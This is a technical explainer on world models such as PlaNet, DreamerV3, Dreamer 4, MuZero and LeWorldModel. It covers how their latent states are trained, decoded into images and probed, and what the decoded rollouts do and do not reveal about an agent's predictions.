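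The other two terms compare the encoder's distribution $q$ with the prediction $p$. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

which is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as $p$ gives less probability to the codes that $q$ favors. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The two terms are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p]\right), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p)]\right)$$

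where sg (stop-gradient) tells the training program to treat a distribution as fixed. The dynamics loss leaves the encoder alone and moves the prediction towards it. The representation loss does the reverse, and pushes the encoder to choose codes that are easier to predict. Its weight is only 0.1, so mostly the prediction adapts to the encoder.

The max keeps the encoder from discarding information about the images to make its codes easier to predict. In the extreme case, every image would get the same code, which would be perfectly predictable but uninformative. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat, both terms are constant, so training concentrates on the prediction loss.

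Suppose a ball hits a post and bounces left or right with equal probability. Before the impact, the best possible $p$ gives 0.5 to each side. After the next frame shows the ball going left, $q$ gives nearly all its probability to left. The divergence is about $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$ nats, which is under the threshold, so training does not reduce it. Reducing it would be a mistake, since the direction of the bounce was unpredictable.

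The threshold also allows mediocre predictions. If $q$ is certain of a code, the divergence is the negative log of the probability $p$ assigned to that code, which drops below 1 nat once that probability reaches 0.37. In an otherwise predictable scene, a ball that always bounces left could therefore go right in a good share of simulated rollouts, and neither term would correct the error.

### Why the decoder works on simulated latents

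The decoder trains on codes drawn from $q$ but receives codes drawn from $p$ in a rollout. The dynamics loss makes this swap reasonable. Averaged over many bounces, the divergence is smallest when $p$ equals the average of the encoder's distributions for the possible next frames, here half left and half right. A draw from $p$ is then a code that the encoder could have produced from one of those frames, and the decoder was trained on such codes.

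In published examples, decoded rollouts match the real frames well. PlaNet predicted 50 frames of a simulated running cheetah almost to the pixel, starting from five real frames. DreamerV3 also started from five frames and predicted the next 45, both for a maze and for a four-legged robot. A few examples can't show how often the predictions fail to match, which can happen for several reasons.

The loss compares $p$ with $q$ only one step ahead, using a memory built from observed codes, as at rollout depth 1. From depth 2 onwards the memory comes from simulated codes, and no term of the loss covers that case. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues point out that this would be harmless if one-step predictions were perfect, but a model of limited size doesn't make perfect predictions. They tried latent overshooting, which also trains predictions made two or more steps ahead to match the encoder. It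 helped other designs a good deal but slightly lowered the RSSM's performance, so the final version of PlaNet omits it. DreamerV3's loss has no such term either.

$p$ also predicts each variable of the code separately, which can make samples inconsistent. Suppose two variables both record the direction of the bounce. The model draws them independently, so half of the samples combine "left" in one with "right" in the other, and the decoder has never received such a code from the encoder. Storing separate probabilities for an object being in the gripper and on the table causes the same error. The representation loss discourages recording the direction twice, because the total is then 2 × 0.69 = 1.39 nats, which is over the threshold, while recording it once stays under the threshold and adds no penalty.

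The model can also reach situations for which it has little or no training data. An agent trained inside the simulation tends to seek out these situations if they yield high reward. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting and, in some rollouts, made fireballs vanish as they formed. The decoder rendered all of this as ordinary game scenes.

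A small divergence between $q$ and $p$ does not prove that the simulation is good. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) studied DreamerV3 on a maze task with almost no reward, where the rewards it predicted in simulation reached 50 times the real ones. The divergence had collapsed about 50,000 steps earlier. The measure is probably misleading because $q$ and $p$ agree perfectly when the code contains nothing worth predicting.

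### Decoding step k

With a trained RSSM, decoding step $k$ of a plan needs no further training:

1. Run the model on the real observations up to time $t$ and keep $h_t$ and $z_t$.
2. Compute the next memory from the current memory, the current code and the planned action.
3. Draw the next code from $p$, using the new memory, and save both.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rollout reaches depth $k$.
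5. Give $h_{t+k}$ and $\hat z_{t+k}$ to the decoder.
6. Go back to step 2, starting again from $h_t$ and $z_t$ with another random seed, for as many samples as needed.

The dynamics model never receives the decoded images, so a bad image at step 3 does not affect step 4. One can decode only the interesting steps, or save the latents and decode the whole rollout later. PlaNet decodes no images while planning because it compares plans by their predicted rewards.

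The decoder needs both parts of the latent state, the memory $h$ and the sampled code, because they hold different information. In the step when the ball bounces, every sample with the same history has the same memory, since the model computes $h$ before it draws the code. Only the code records which way the ball went. One step later, the memory also contains the direction. When a cup is hidden behind a box, it has no pixels in the current frame, so the code need not contain it, and the memory has to retain it until it comes back into view. The two parts must also come from the same sample. Combining the memory from a rollout where the ball went left with the code from one where it went right produces a state that occurs in neither rollout.

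The reward and continuation heads take the same inputs, and their outputs have known meanings. Suppose the continuation head gives 0.99 for each of the first four steps of a plan and 0.7 for the fifth. The chance that the episode survives all five is 0.99⁴ × 0.7 = 0.67, and the drop is a reason to look at the image of step 5. The reward head returns probabilities for a range of possible rewards, which DreamerV3 averages into one number. An average of 5 could mean a certain reward of 5 or an even chance of 0 and 10, so the probabilities are worth saving too.

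### Samples and averages

A single decoded image shows only one sampled outcome. If the ball goes left, the image doesn't show that it was equally likely to go right.

Decoding each sampled latent state separately shows the different ways a rollout could continue. If a ball could go left or right, some samples give a clear picture of the ball on the left and others give a clear picture of it on the right. In DreamerV3, each variable of a latent code has a 1 for the value it takes and a 0 for every other value. Averaging the codes for "left" and "right" before decoding gives a 0.5 in two places. The encoder never produces such a code, so the decoder might draw a blur, two faint balls, or one ball in the middle, where no ball can go.

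The samples can then be counted. If the ball goes left in 11 of 20 samples, the estimated probability is 0.55, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{20}} = 0.11$$

so 20 samples can't distinguish an even chance from odds of two to one. Bringing the standard error down to 0.03 takes about 275 samples. For a question about several steps, each sample has to stay together as one history. A count at step 5 and another at step 6 do not show whether the ball that went left at step 5 is still on the left at step 6.

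Picking the most probable code at every step is no better than averaging, because unlikely events then never happen. If a monster has a 5% chance of shooting at each step, the most probable code never includes a fireball, although the chance of at least one shot in 50 steps is 92%. When Ha and Schmidhuber set the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to 0.1, the simulated monsters never shot. An agent trained in that simulation survived there for an average of 2,086 of 2,100 possible time steps, but for only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random. For an agent trained at a temperature of 1.15, the averages were 918 in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

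The type of distribution also affects how clear the samples are. A normal distribution has a single peak. If "left" (−1) and "right" (+1) are equally likely, the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 38% of its draws fall between −0.5 and 0.5, closer to the middle than to either side. PlaNet's code has this limitation, although its memory update can sort such draws into left and right at the next step. Ha and Schmidhuber used a mixture of five normal distributions, partly so that their model could switch between a monster shooting and not shooting. Categorical variables can assign a probability of 0.5 to each side and none to the middle. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (DreamerV2, 2020) found that they also led to better play than normal distributions in many Atari games.

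An image decoded from a single sample can also be blurry, because a decoder trained with squared error learns to output the average of all images that fit the latent state. If the latent state doesn't encode which side the ball is on, the output with the lowest expected error shows a half-bright ball on each side. If every sample shows the same blur, the latent state probably lacks the information, but if the samples are sharp and differ from each other, the uncertainty is in the prediction.

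Differences between samples can also come from errors in the model. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) gave DreamerV2's world model 15 real frames and decoded five rollouts of the next 35, all with the same actions. Towards the end, an object changed color. Pushing a block doesn't change its color, so this variation doesn't reflect a real possible outcome. A model that updates only part of its memory at each step kept the color and shape of a red block and brought it close to its goal in four of five rollouts.

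DreamerV3 also adds randomness on purpose, giving each variable in its code a 1% chance of taking a completely random value. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced this to prevent sudden spikes in the divergence during training. With 32 variables in the code, about 28% of simulated steps would include at least one such draw. A strange object that appears in one sample out of 20 may be only a result of this added randomness. The count of 11 in 20 is therefore an estimate of how often the ball goes left in the model's simulations, and finding the frequency for real balls requires observing them.

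### What the decoder does not supply

A decoded image can show that a glass is near the edge of a table, but getting a named quantity, such as "4 centimeters from the edge", requires a probe. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues fitted small networks as probes to the frozen PlaNet model and recovered most of the simulator's positions and velocities. A still image cannot show velocity, even when the latent state contains it.

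Small objects contribute little to the reconstruction loss, which adds up errors over all pixels. PlaNet's images measure 64 by 64 pixels with three color values each, or 12,288 numbers in total. Suppose a ball covers four pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out adds 12 × 0.5² = 3 to the loss. Getting the brightness of the whole image wrong by a barely visible 0.03 adds 12,288 × 0.03², or about 11. Fixing the brightness therefore reduces the loss more than drawing the ball does, even if the ball is central to the game. Ha and Schmidhuber's autoencoder reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom, which had no bearing on the game, but failed to reproduce the road tiles in the car race, which the car had to visit to score. It also got the number of monsters wrong.

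When the latent state lacks a detail, the decoder can fill it in with something learned from other images. *Imagined Memorisation*, which investigated whether world models leak their training data, found traces of memorized frames in DreamerV3 and IRIS and concluded that the memorization is concentrated in the decoder pathway. A sharp, detailed image is therefore weak evidence that its details come from the latent state.

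The decoder's output also doesn't show when a rollout has gone wrong. When the model receives real images, the divergence between $q$ and $p$ measures how far each new image departs from the prediction. If $p$ had given "left" a probability of only 0.01 and the ball went left, the divergence would be 4.6 nats instead of 0.69. A rollout has no new images and therefore no $q$, so this divergence can't be computed. The spread of $p$ is still available, but it measures only how uncertain the prediction is, and a wrong prediction can have a small spread.

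### How DreamerV3 stores memory

The decoder shows what is in the latent state but not which parts of it affect the agent's behavior. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts. They found that DreamerV3 stores memories sparsely, and that small subnetworks, or circuits, store the memories and act on them. To find the circuits, they used a method that learns which parameters can be switched off without hurting the agent's performance. The smallest circuits that kept full task performance had 0.16% of the original parameters, which would be 320,000 in a model with 200 million.

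The circuits appear early in training. When Sobotka and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuits in partly trained agents, the agents performed better. They also changed agents' behavior by editing parameters within the circuits, with an average success rate of 90%.

These findings suggest that one could learn what the agent remembers from a small part of its memory instead of the whole vector of several thousand numbers. But Sobotka and colleagues selected the circuits because they preserved the agent's performance. An agent may do its task well while ignoring a glass at the edge of the table, so a circuit that is enough for the task may not be enough to predict what happens to the glass. The full latent state is therefore still the right input for the decoder.

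### Dreamer 4 and later models

*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) replaced DreamerV3's recurrent core with a structured state-space model, a type of network that can process all steps of a training sequence at once. To make this possible, the encoder processes each image without using the memory. The new core also has an internal state besides $h$, which the agent needed access to on memory tasks. A recording of such a model should include this state, because a rollout can't resume without it.

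Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, uses a transformer instead of a recurrent core. A tokenizer network first learns to compress each video frame into a grid of continuous numbers and to reconstruct the frame from them. The researchers then freeze the tokenizer and train the transformer to predict the numbers for the next frame from the actions and the numbers for earlier frames. The transformer uses the stored frames directly and has no running memory. By training inside this model, Dreamer 4 learned from recordings alone to find diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

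| Model | Memory of earlier steps | Random component | Input to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber's model | Recurrent network | Mixture of five normal distributions | Code |
| PlaNet | Recurrent network | Normal distribution | Memory and code |
| DreamerV2, DreamerV3 | Recurrent network | Categorical variables | Memory and code |
| Dreamer 4 | Stored numbers for earlier frames | Noise, refined in four passes | Numbers for this frame and earlier ones |

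Rollouts in Dreamer 4 can still be decoded, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap did so to show that their agent's simulated training included breaking blocks and using crafting tables. The procedure differs slightly from that for an RSSM. The transformer starts each frame from random noise and refines it in four passes, so only the result of the last pass is ready to decode. The decoder also uses earlier frames, so it needs more than the numbers for step 5. Two samples differ because they start from different noise, and showing both of the ball's possible bounces still requires several samples.

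Dreamer 4 also changes the link between observed and simulated latents. It trains the transformer to match the tokenizer's output directly, by squared error, with no divergence term. The tokenizer is frozen, so it cannot adapt to make its output easier to predict. To keep small errors from building up over a rollout, the transformer predicts the finished latents rather than the direction of change, and it works from earlier frames with slight noise added. Another difference is that the reward head receives a description of the task, but the part of the transformer that predicts frames does not. The same simulated frames can therefore have different predicted rewards depending on the task.

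The tokenizer's numbers are no easier for a person to interpret than an RSSM's code. In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) tried to organize these numbers in a Dreamer 4-type model. They recoded the 4,096 numbers for each frame into four groups, according to whether the agent can control what the group represents and whether it matters for the reward. An added network converts the groups back into the tokenizer's format, so the original decoder can still draw every simulated step. When only the background of a scene changed, most of the resulting change was outside the two groups meant for reward-relevant information. Planning scores on ten familiar tasks also rose slightly, from 0.175 to 0.199, on a scale where 0 is random action and 1 is expert performance.

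The method does not guarantee that these groups match their labels. Only the two "controllable" groups receive the action as an input, but all four come from the whole frame, which already shows the action's effect. The position of the robot's arm could therefore end up in an "uncontrollable" group.

Other recent variants of Dreamer drop the image decoder. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) argues that reconstructing images can make an agent focus on visually rich details that are irrelevant to the task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two such variants, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, which keep the recurrent memory and the random code but learn by matching encodings of images. Their rollouts run the same way as DreamerV3's, but seeing step 5 as an image requires training a decoder first.

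## Adding decoders and encoders to models that lack them

A model without a decoder can simulate the steps of a plan, but seeing those steps requires an added network. The information that network can recover depends on what the model learned to predict.

### What models without a decoder learn

MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games with no knowledge of their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from an encoder $E$, a dynamics model $F$ and a prediction network $P$:

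$$s^0 = E(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = F(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = P(s^k)$$

Here $s^k$ is the latent state after $k$ simulated moves, $r^k$ is the predicted reward, $v^k$ is the value and $p^k$ is the policy, given as a probability for each possible next move. In training, the model simulates five steps along a recorded game and minimizes

$$L_{\text{MuZero}} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\right]$$

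plus a small penalty on large weights. The targets are the actual reward $u$, the result $G$ and the move probabilities $\pi$ that a full search produced. None of them is a picture of the board. Two positions with the same prospects and the same good moves can therefore share a latent state, even if their stones differ. If a robot trained this way earned its reward only for putting a cup in a container, its latent state could omit a glass that never gets in the cup's way.

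TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots, also predicts rewards and values. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, left out the decoder because raw observations are hard to predict over long periods, and predicting them well doesn't necessarily lead to good control. They did add a term that MuZero lacks:

$$\left\| \hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(E(o_{t+1})) \right\|^2$$

This keeps the simulated latent close to the encoding of the actual next observation, but it doesn't make the encoder include the glass. On most of TD-MPC2's 104 tasks, the observation is a list of measurements, so a decoder would output quantities such as joint angles instead of an image.

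JEPA models depend almost entirely on predicting encodings. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained one from camera images and actions, with no rewards, using two terms:

$$\left\| \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \right\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

With the prediction term alone, the encoder could give every image the same latent, a failure known as collapse. SIGReg prevents this by projecting a batch of latents $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and penalizing any departure from a normal distribution. Identical latents would project to a single point, so the encoder has to spread its latents out. To do that, it must encode some differences between images, but the loss doesn't determine which ones.

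### Training the decoder with the model or afterwards

Training a decoder jointly with the world model adds the decoder's reconstruction error to the model's loss. Gradients from that error pass back through the decoder into the encoder and the dynamics model, which changes the latents. The alternative is to finish training the model, freeze it, and fit a decoder to pairs of latents and images. This leaves the latents unchanged, but the decoder can recover only what they already contain.

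Suppose a model gives the same latent to two scenes that differ only in whether a glass is upright or on its side. A decoder trained afterwards receives the same input for both scenes, so it will typically produce a blur of the two, and a bigger decoder won't help. Training the encoder and decoder together would penalize the encoder for merging the scenes until it gave them different latents, but the researcher would then be studying a different model from the original.

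Hegde and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the training signal matters. They compared LeWAM, which has no decoder, with a model that works on the codes of an image autoencoder. Linear probes recovered the positions of the irrelevant moving objects with an average R² of 0.73 from the second model and 0.00 from LeWAM. The two models were nearly equal on the robot and the relevant objects (0.78 and 0.80). The model with the image codes is therefore preferable for tracking irrelevant objects. However, training a model to reconstruct images doesn't guarantee that it will represent those objects. A Dreamer-type model trained this way scored 0.81 for the irrelevant objects on one task and 0.00 on another.

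*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) uses a mixed design. It trains its world model to reconstruct the embeddings of a large pretrained vision network, which contain less visual noise than raw pixels. A separate decoder turns predicted embeddings into images for viewing, but its gradients are blocked from reaching the world model. This has the same effect as fitting the decoder afterwards, even if both networks train at the same time.

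### Encoders for comparing states

Answering some questions about a rollout requires an encoder instead of a decoder. An auxiliary encoder maps a state into latent space to provide a reference for the simulated latents. The model's own encoder can often do this.

| Task | Network | Input |
|---|---|---|
| See what the model predicts at step 5 | Decoder | The simulated latent |
| Check step 5 against what happened | Encoder | The real observation from step 5 |
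| Ask how close each step comes to a chosen situation | Encoder | A photograph or rendering of that situation |
| Ask the same about a situation described in words | Text-to-latent network | The description |

Encoding the real later observation works only for plans that the robot carried out, but it can also supply a training target, as in TD-MPC2. A planner can encode a chosen situation before the robot moves, as the planners in LeWorldModel and *LaLa-World* do with a picture of the goal. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) predicts the goal's latent from an instruction, so it doesn't need a picture.

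The distance to the goal's latent is more informative when someone computes it at every step instead of only the last. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, trained a controller on top of LeWorldModel to push a T-shaped block to a target, a task called Push-T. They compared two plans for a goal that was only one step away:

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
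| Delays arrival | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Arrives and stays | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

The plans score equally when only step 5 counts. But the controller replanned after every step, so if each new plan reached the goal at its step 5, the arrival kept moving later. That controller succeeded in 52% of trials. When Bansal and colleagues trained it to arrive at the step when the goal was due, success rose to 94%.

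The same calculation could warn about accidents. A person could photograph the table with the glass knocked over, encode the photograph, and look for a step at which the simulated latents come close to its encoding. However, the distance reflects the whole picture, so a difference in the arm's position may contribute more to it than the glass does. Several photographs with the arm in different places would help, and so would matching photographs with the glass upright. If the encoder doesn't represent the glass, the distance won't show whether it has been knocked over.

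### When simulated latents go elsewhere

Decoders trained later and distances between latents both rely on observed and simulated latents being similar for the same situation. In MuZero they often aren't. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state is the car's position and velocity. The researchers used latents of four numbers, so they could plot almost all of each latent in three dimensions.

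MuZero recovered much of the true state even though its training targets came only from rewards. It also stretched and folded the state space so that states the car could quickly reach from one another lay close together. This is encouraging for readouts, at least on a problem this small, because getting out of the valley depends on position and velocity.

De Vries and colleagues then plotted one successful run in two ways. For one curve, they encoded each real state along the run. For the other, they encoded only the starting state and simulated the rest with the same actions. The curves should have overlapped, but the simulated one moved into a different region of latent space. They saw this repeatedly. It happens because MuZero's loss trains simulated latents to give the right value and policy, and a latent far from the encoded one can do that just as well.

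A decoder fitted only to encoded latents would have no training data from that region, so its picture of step 5 could be nonsense even if the simulated latent contained all the information about the car.

De Vries and colleagues tried two remedies, each an extra loss term. One pulls the simulated latent towards the encoding of the real state, and the other trains a decoder to recover the real state from the simulated latent. On MountainCar, both made the agent learn faster, especially the first, though plain MuZero eventually reached the same performance. Neither helped on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The researchers suspect that the extra terms matter most when rewards are rare, because the ordinary loss then provides little signal for training the latents.

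They also let the agents see the real state only at intervals. All the agents still solved MountainCar with 10 steps between observations. One agent, trained to keep its simulated latents close to the encoded ones, solved it with gaps of up to 200 steps. The researchers ran this test only once per setting, so the 200-step result is less certain than the 10-step result.

### A decoder for MuZero

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, applied both remedies to larger games. They trained one model each for Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 15 × 15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The joint loss is

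$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d \sum_{k=0}^{5} \ell^d\left(o_{t+k}, D(s^k)\right) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{5} \ell^c\left(E(o_{t+k}), s^k\right)$$

The decoder term compares the decoded latent with the real board or frame at the start and at each of the five simulated steps. This trains the decoder on simulated latents and trains the dynamics model to keep them decodable. The consistency term compares each simulated latent with the encoding of the corresponding real observation.

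For the board games, Guei and colleagues set the decoder's weight $\lambda_d$ to 1 and left out the consistency term, which made almost no difference in Go. Atari needed $\lambda_d = 25$ and $\lambda_c = 1$. In Breakout, most reconstructions were wrong when $\lambda_d$ was 15 or less, and the consistency term made them much clearer. Large weights occasionally made the decoder's loss spike, which damaged both play and reconstructions, so the researchers also limited the size of the decoder's updates.

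To find out whether the decoder had harmed the models, they trained a copy of each without it:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1089 | 1000 | Elo rating |
| Gomoku | 1049 | 1000 | Elo rating |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Average score |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Average score |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Average score |

An Elo lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about 62% of games, but this lead is not good evidence that the decoder helped, because the other Go models in the study vary just as much. Guei and colleagues trained eight versions with different weights for the two extra terms, and their ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend. The table supports the paper's conclusion that adding a decoder did not change playing strength much overall. The latents may still have changed, since two models can play equally well and represent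 the board differently. The decoded pictures therefore describe the MuZero trained with a decoder, and not necessarily one trained without it.

### How long the pictures stay legible

Before simulating anything, the researchers decoded latents of real observations. The decoded stones were accurate for positions from recent training games. The Atari frames were mostly right, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurry in Ms. Pacman. All five models did worse on positions from the start of training, when play was still poor. Those positions had become unfamiliar, and the decoder drew blurry stones where there were none.

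In the rollouts, decoded boards stayed clear for a few moves and were blurry by move 20. Some of the wrong stones in Gomoku also appeared when the researchers encoded and decoded the real position, so the dynamics model didn't cause all of them. Atari frames got worse sooner, starting with small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts.

Guei and colleagues also simulated whole games from the first move and compared the decoded observations with the real ones. In board games, the decoded observations continued to follow the real game despite mistakes in individual positions. In Atari games, they did so only when each rollout was five steps long, as in training.

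The researchers attribute the difference to how complicated the images are. The actions may also matter. In Go, the rollout receives both players' moves, which completely determine the next board. In Ms. Pacman, it receives only the player's moves, so the model has to predict where the ghosts will go. MuZero's dynamics model makes a single prediction with no random component, so if it can't predict which way a ghost will turn, a blurred image is to be expected.

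### Impossible positions in the search tree

MuZero chooses a move by simulating many continuations, which form a tree. Each simulation follows promising moves down the tree, adds a new position at the end, and passes that position's value back up. Guei and colleagues decoded the positions in one tree from a Gomoku game and compared each with the real board after the same moves.

The decoder drew the legal positions accurately. But the tree also contained moves onto occupied points and moves made after the game was over, since the rules don't constrain MuZero's simulations. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry.

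Blur is therefore a useful warning sign in this model, but it shouldn't be relied on in other models, because the faulty maze rollout in *MEND* decoded to ordinary pictures.

White's late row of five did not affect the value, which still favored Black. To test whether this was typical, Guei and colleagues simulated 500 games to their end and continued each for another 100 moves. The values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. This matters because positions past the end are common in the tree when a game is nearly over, and more so in larger trees. The finding also shows that different readouts of one latent can fail at different times. A blurry board with a correct value suggests that the latent still encodes the result of the game but no longer encodes where the stones are.

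Guei and colleagues have released the trained models with their decoders, so other people can decode search trees without training MuZero themselves.

### Why planning tolerates the errors

MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because it doesn't rely on any single simulated position. The score of a move is the average value of the positions below it in the tree. If $\mu$ is the correct value and $\delta_i$ the error at position $i$, the average over $n$ positions is

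$$\bar v = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i$$

Averaging reduces error because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors were independent and typically 0.3 in size, the average over 15 positions would be off by about $0.3/\sqrt{15}$, or 0.08. Errors within one rollout aren't independent, because each latent comes from the one before, so averaging helps less than this. In Go, Guei and colleagues still found much lower errors for averages over 15 or 30 steps than for single values.

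Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the positions share, but such an error may be harmless. If every move's estimated value is 0.2 too high, the best move still ranks highest. In Pong, the values were consistently too high or too low by a limited amount, and averaging over more steps made no difference, but the model still played almost perfectly. MuZero also starts a new search from the real observation at every turn, so errors from the previous search don't carry over.

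Guei and colleagues also argue mathematically that the search still finds the best move in the long run if the average error goes to zero. They assume this condition based on their measurements, but their results suggest that it doesn't always hold. The Go and Gomoku models got stronger with more simulations per move, but the Breakout and Ms. Pacman models got weaker once the number reached the thousands. A search that looks at more positions has more chances to find one whose value is far too high.

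Someone reading a rollout doesn't benefit from this averaging, because a picture of step 5 shows one simulated state with all its errors. MuZero can pick the right move from a search tree full of wrong boards, so good play is weak evidence that any particular board is right.

### A decoder fitted afterwards

LeWorldModel is trained without reconstructing images, and its latent state has 192 numbers per frame. After training, Maes and colleagues fitted a decoder that divides the image into 196 patches and predicts each patch from the same latent. On Push-T, where an agent shown as a dot pushes a block, the decoded rollouts followed the real movements of both.

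Probes show more exactly what the latents contain. A small network can find information that a linear probe misses. The table shows the mean squared error for three quantities in Push-T, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. PLDM is another JEPA model that learns from images alone. DINO-WM predicts the features of a vision network pretrained on about 124 million images.

| Quantity | Probe | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
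|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | Linear | 0.052 | 0.090 | 1.888 |
| Agent's location | Small network | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Block's location | Linear | 0.029 | 0.122 | 0.006 |
| Block's location | Small network | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Block's angle | Linear | 0.187 | 0.446 | 0.050 |
| Block's angle | Small network | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.009 |

LeWorldModel did better than PLDM throughout and came close to DINO-WM. DINO-WM's error of 1.888 is odd because those predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the true locations, so they must have been on the wrong scale or shifted. The block's angle was the hardest to recover, but most of it could still be recovered with a small network.

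Results were less even for a robot arm moving a cube. The small network recovered the cube's position with a correlation of 0.999, but its rotation about the vertical axis with only 0.164 and the gripper's rotation with 0.213. In the decoded rollouts, the cube likewise moved to the right place, but the gripper's angle was not preserved. This makes the model unsuitable for checking whether a cup will arrive at the right angle, even if the decoded images look good.

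Other models provide much more information to a decoder added later. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains one for a real robot arm on the features of V-JEPA 2, a large pretrained video model, which form a 32 × 32 grid with 1,408 numbers at each point. *H-JEPA* (2026) represents each frame with latents at several levels of a hierarchy, and a separate probe for each level shows which levels a quantity can be decoded from.

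A decoder added after training should be tested separately before anyone attributes a bad image to the world model. Bansal and colleagues fitted decoders to LeWorldModel's latents for two tasks and compared their errors with those from always predicting the average image. In TwoRooms, where a dot moves between two rooms, the decoder's error was 324 times smaller. In Push-T, it was 7.1 times smaller on held-out frames from the same cache as the training frames, but only 3.7 times smaller on fresh frames. The lower figure is more reliable because neighboring video frames are nearly identical, and a random split puts some of them in both the training and held-out sets. Splitting by whole episodes avoids this.

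The researchers then compared decoded observed latents with decoded simulated latents, as in *Mind the Gap*, and placed the real frame alongside. In one TwoRooms rollout, the decoded observed latents matched the real frames throughout, but the simulated dot got stuck at the wall while the real one went through the doorway, so the dynamics model was at fault. In Push-T, the frame was already blurry after encoding and decoding alone, so blur in the rollout was weak evidence of a fault in the model.

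Maes and colleagues also tested joint training with a decoder. When they added a reconstruction loss, success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that the loss made the model encode visual details that are irrelevant to control. The results varied between training runs, by 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, it is a reason not to assume that adding a decoder would affect other models as little as it affected MuZero.

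### A recurrent model without reconstruction

DreamerV3 seems like a model that can't do without its decoder, since its performance depends mainly on the image loss. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, removed that loss and put a prediction of encodings in its place. A feature extractor turns each image into a vector $u_t$ that does not depend on the memory. An added network $g$ predicts the next vector from the next memory state, and training maximizes the cosine similarity between the two:

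$$L_{\text{CDP}} = -\sum_t \cos\left(\mathrm{sg}(u_{t+1}),\, g(h_{t+1})\right)$$

The memory, the random code and the losses that align $p$ with $q$ all remain.

Crafter is a simplified version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements. Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% on it and DreamerV3 scored 14.5%, a difference that could be chance. Removing the new loss lowered Dreamer-CDP's score to 3.2%, and removing the alignment losses lowered it to 6.3%. Two earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction had scored 4.7% and 7.3%. However, Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward than DreamerV3, 9.8 against 11.7.

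To see what Dreamer-CDP had learned, Hauri and Zenke trained a decoder without passing its gradients back to the world model. Reading step 5 with this decoder works as in DreamerV3, but an object missing from the decoded image may never have been in the latent. DreamerV3's training pushed the latent to include everything in the image, though only weakly for small objects, while Dreamer-CDP's training did not.

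### Choosing between the two

For an existing model, fitting a decoder is the better starting point. It takes little compute, it can't harm the model, and the pictures come from the model that the robot uses. Before decoding any rollouts, one should decode real frames from episodes that weren't used to train the decoder. If the glass appears in those pictures, one can use the decoder to look for it at step 5. If it doesn't, one can use a probe for the glass's position to check whether the latent lacks it or the decoder failed to draw it.

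Joint training makes sense when the latent lacks something people need to see and retraining is possible. The retrained model should be compared with a copy trained without the decoder, over several training runs of each, because runs of the same design can differ by more than the decoder's effect. The weight on the decoder's loss can start low and increase until the pictures are good enough. The robot then has to use the retrained model; otherwise, the pictures won't show the predictions behind its decisions.

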